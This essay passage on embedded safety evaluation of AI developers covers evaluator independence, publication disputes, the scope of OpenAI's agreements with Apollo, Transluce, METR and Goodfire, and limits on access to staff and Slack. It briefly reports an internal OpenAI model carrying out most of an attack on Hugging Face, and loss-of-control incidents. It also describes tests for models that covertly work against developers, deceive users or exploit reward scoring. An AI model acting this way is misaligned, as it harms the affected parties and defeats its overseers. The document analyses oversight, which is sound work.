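According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators with access comparable to an employee's could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, speak directly to staff, and verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. They would differ from the Hugging Face team mainly in their freedom to change what they investigate. An employee who finds something odd in a training log can ask a colleague about it and look at another team's records the same afternoon, while a visiting evaluator with an agreed list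 of documents has to negotiate again to see anything else.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. The details of access and reporting were still unsettled. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised to name other evaluators within weeks, and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

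The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators, that the evaluators have no other significant business with those companies, and that no payment depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. A critical report from Faculty could therefore damage a product that its parent company, Accenture, helps to sell.

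Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, although Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. This does not breach the letter, which rules out only payments that depend on the findings. But even a fixed fee leaves a conflict of interest if the client can decline to renew the contract.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free use of their models for its assessments. Critics still doubt its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Qualified auditors are scarce, and a strict rule on personal ties might exclude most of them.

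### The dispute over publication

Amodei wrote in his essay that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, in an October article carried by The Indian Express, cited two people who knew about the talks as saying that both companies had sought strict control over publication as recently as 5 October.

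By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

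The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures would probably reduce leaks, but observation would make staff less willing to talk, and the ban would spread the few qualified evaluators more thinly.

The harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, to protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some information from the Hugging Face report about how it had trained and used the internal model that carried out most of the attack. Anyone trying to work out why the model behaved as it did would want that information.

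During these talks OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but the manager gave no details. OpenAI said the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied retreating from outside evaluation. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who saw a colleague fired after working with evaluators will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

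### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. The first three evaluate AI models for safety risks. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

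The table draws on the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter thezvi, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Question or task | Access to records and staff | Reports and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems; staff approved by OpenAI | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
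| Transluce (six weeks) | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents; researchers who can provide context | One public report with redactions and no results on internal-only models; the full version goes to a board committee |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, records of training and testing, and monitoring records from that run | Public findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
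| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and improving alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it deceives users or exploits flaws in the automatic scoring used in reinforcement learning.

Transluce says its access will not be comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more material during the visit, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and desks, but pays no fee. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the same committee that will receive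 the full report.

The length of a visit determines which parts of a model's development the evaluators can watch. If a major model comes out about every 110 days, as in the estimate cited earlier, a six-week visit has about a 38% chance of coinciding with a release. Apollo's four months should include at least one. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and runs over Christmas, when some of the engineers it needs may be away. The pilot will mostly examine existing tests and transcripts, so a short visit makes more sense for Transluce than it would for Apollo. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results influence release decisions.

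Goodfire's assignment resembles consulting more than auditing. The main readers of its findings are the OpenAI researchers whose models it will help improve, and Mowshowitz compares the assignment to contract work. The work may well make training safer, but a reader who wants an independent judgement of OpenAI will learn more from the other three.

None of the four assignments includes counting chips or compute accounting, so an undeclared run could escape all of them.

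### What METR had asked for

In October METR published a proposal for assessing the alignment of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the aim was to understand the worst outcomes the agents could plausibly cause. Ideally, evaluators studying unreleased models would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. Mowshowitz adds that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example.

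OpenAI agreed to let METR assess one reinforcement learning run. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Within the run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two have also agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

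METR therefore got some of the depth it wanted, but much less of the scope. Suppose one of ten recent training runs gave a model a dangerous habit, and METR would certainly find it by examining that run. If the run OpenAI opened is no more likely than the others to be the bad one, METR has a 10% chance of finding the habit. A shallower survey of all ten runs, with a 30% chance of finding it, would be better. But the largest run may also be the riskiest. If it has a 50% chance of being the bad one, examining only that run is better.

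OpenAI's choice of its largest run is therefore defensible for studying what its most powerful training method does to a model, but it is a poor substitute for METR's survey for finding out how often OpenAI's agents misbehave or whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. The August investigation also had to leave out the question of a wider pattern.

### Approved staff and no Slack

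In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would presumably not go to Apollo.

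Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff talk to one another. METR can learn a great deal about a training run from checkpoints and logs without reading messages, but an auditor who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning may find the answer only in those messages. Under the AI Assurance Levels, auditors would read internal messages about safety from the third level upwards.

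The most serious gap, in Mowshowitz's view, is that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In September, Anthropic had listed that check among the purposes of embedded evaluation. The four assessors may find a broken commitment while studying something else, but none of them is assigned to look for one.

Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that during his last week at the company, outside auditors were haggling over small improvements in access, although Altman had publicly promised them far more. *Mother Jones*, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they would investigate. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, thought METR's scope was extremely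 narrow but considered the projects a reasonable first step.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is probably true, but it does not answer the complaint, because Altman promised the access an employee has and the agreements provide only what a contractor with a defined job would get.

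### Why the evaluators accepted

Transluce expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had, and to use the pilot to prepare for the larger assessment in 2027. It also says embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. METR thinks it must maintain good relations with companies to do its work, and it praised OpenAI for bringing in investigators before finishing its own inquiry.

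The August investigation gives this approach some support. OpenAI first offered the team two days and 285 transcripts, but by the end the team had received three times as many days and more than four times as many transcripts. If the team had refused the first offer, it might never have received the additional access. However, OpenAI was then under intense public scrutiny and needed someone credible to explain what had happened. An evaluator who accepts a small pilot when a company is under less scrutiny may have less bargaining power when the pilot ends.

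Four organisations could in principle insist on common terms. The public letter was a step in that direction, and Reuters counted more than 200 signatures by October. But a company that can choose its evaluators can pick those who ask for least, which weakens any evaluator who holds out alone, unless a law or a common standard sets a minimum.

### The right to report a refusal

Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can list the questions it could not assess. It may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

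This right stops readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a finding that nothing is wrong. It can also improve the assessment, because a company that expects its refusals to be published has a reason to refuse less. OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts in August, after the investigators had described the gaps in a draft.

A disclosed refusal is hard to interpret, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding something serious in a set of records. Suppose also that a company with something to hide always refuses to show them, while an honest company refuses half the time to protect trade secrets. A refusal then raises the chance that the company is hiding something to only 18%. If honest companies refused just 5% of the time, a refusal would raise it to 69%. Common standards for access would make refusals much more informative, because honest companies would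 rarely withhold anything on the standard list.

Evaluators can also report only the refusals they know about, and they will not ask for the records of an incident they have never heard of. Without access to Slack or free conversation with staff, they have fewer ways to hear of one. If Apollo uses its right to ask for confirmation, OpenAI may also learn from the request which employee has been talking.

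The ban on publishing Transluce's results on internal-only models is harder to compensate for. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and METR was able to write about it at length. If Transluce finds something similar, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public, which would have to trust the committee to act.

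A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily. California may get some of the evidence through the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November over what its attorney general counted as 80 incidents involving a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack. A court can order a company to produce records and its employees to testify, whereas Transluce can only publish that OpenAI refused.
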